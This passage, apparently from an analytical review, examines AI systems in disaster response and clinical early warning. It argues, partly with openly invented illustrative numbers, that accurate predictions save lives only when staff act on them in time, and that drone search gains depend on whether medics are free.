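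AIDR, a system deployed after an earthquake in Pakistan, sorted more social media posts than relief workers could have read themselves. Volunteers labelled some of the posts to train it, and it reached an AUC of 0.80. That score doesn't measure whether anyone sent help in response to the posts. Another system recognised the content of disaster videos from YouTube with up to 73% accuracy. A language model called DisasterResponseGPT wrote response plans within seconds for people to check, but this saves time only if checking a plan takes less time than writing one.

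Domfeh and Dancy meant to exclude purely theoretical work from their review, but they included a framework for combining expert judgement with AI that they describe as mainly conceptual, and a paper on emergency supplies that has no performance figures. One of the review's clearest measurements of people deciding with AI comes from outside healthcare and disaster response, in an experiment where Rastogi and colleagues asked people to predict whether students would pass a class. Domfeh and Dancy call for rigorous testing in real conditions.

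### Where the benefit gets lost

An accurate warning helps a patient only if staff haven't already noticed the problem, they act on the warning, and treatment starts in time and works. Suppose software gives 100 correct warnings about patients who are getting worse, and staff have already noticed 60 of them. Staff act on 37% of the other 40 warnings, the share of prompts that German trauma teams acted on in the study by Bruckelt and colleagues. That leaves about 15 patients. If treatment starts early enough to matter for two-thirds of them, ten remain, and if it prevents a death in one in five of those cases, the 100 correct warnings save two lives.

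Apart from the 37%, these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why improving the model may be the wrong place to start. Raising the number of correct warnings from 100 to 110 would save 2.2 lives in total if nothing else changed, while getting staff to act on twice as many of the warnings they needed would save four.

Small effects on survival are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group. This helps explain why researchers measure recognition, waiting times or triage categories instead. These are reasonable substitutes for survival only if the later steps work.

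Warnings can also come too late to use, as with the sepsis score that Zhang and colleagues studied, and the AUC doesn't measure this. Even information that arrives early may only move the delay to a later step. DARPA (2026) sums up the hoped-for effect of its contest as "Time Saved = Lives Saved", but time saved in finding a casualty is useful only if someone is free to treat them. Leaving out the walk to the casualty,

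start of treatment = the later of (time found, time a medic is free)

Drones should help most when medics would otherwise spend their time searching, and least when every medic already has a patient. Suppose a drone finds a man after 8 minutes when searchers on foot would have taken 18. If the nearest medic is free from minute 10, she can treat him at minute 10 instead of minute 18. If she is busy until minute 20, treatment starts at minute 20 either way.

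Even then, the drone may help by changing whom the medic treats next. Suppose she becomes free at minute 20, each treatment takes ten minutes, and two casualties are waiting. One will die unless treatment starts by minute 25, while the other can wait an hour. If the medic treats the less urgent casualty first, she will reach the other at minute 30, which is too late. If the map correctly shows which casualty is urgent, both survive, although the medic treats the same number of people in the same time.
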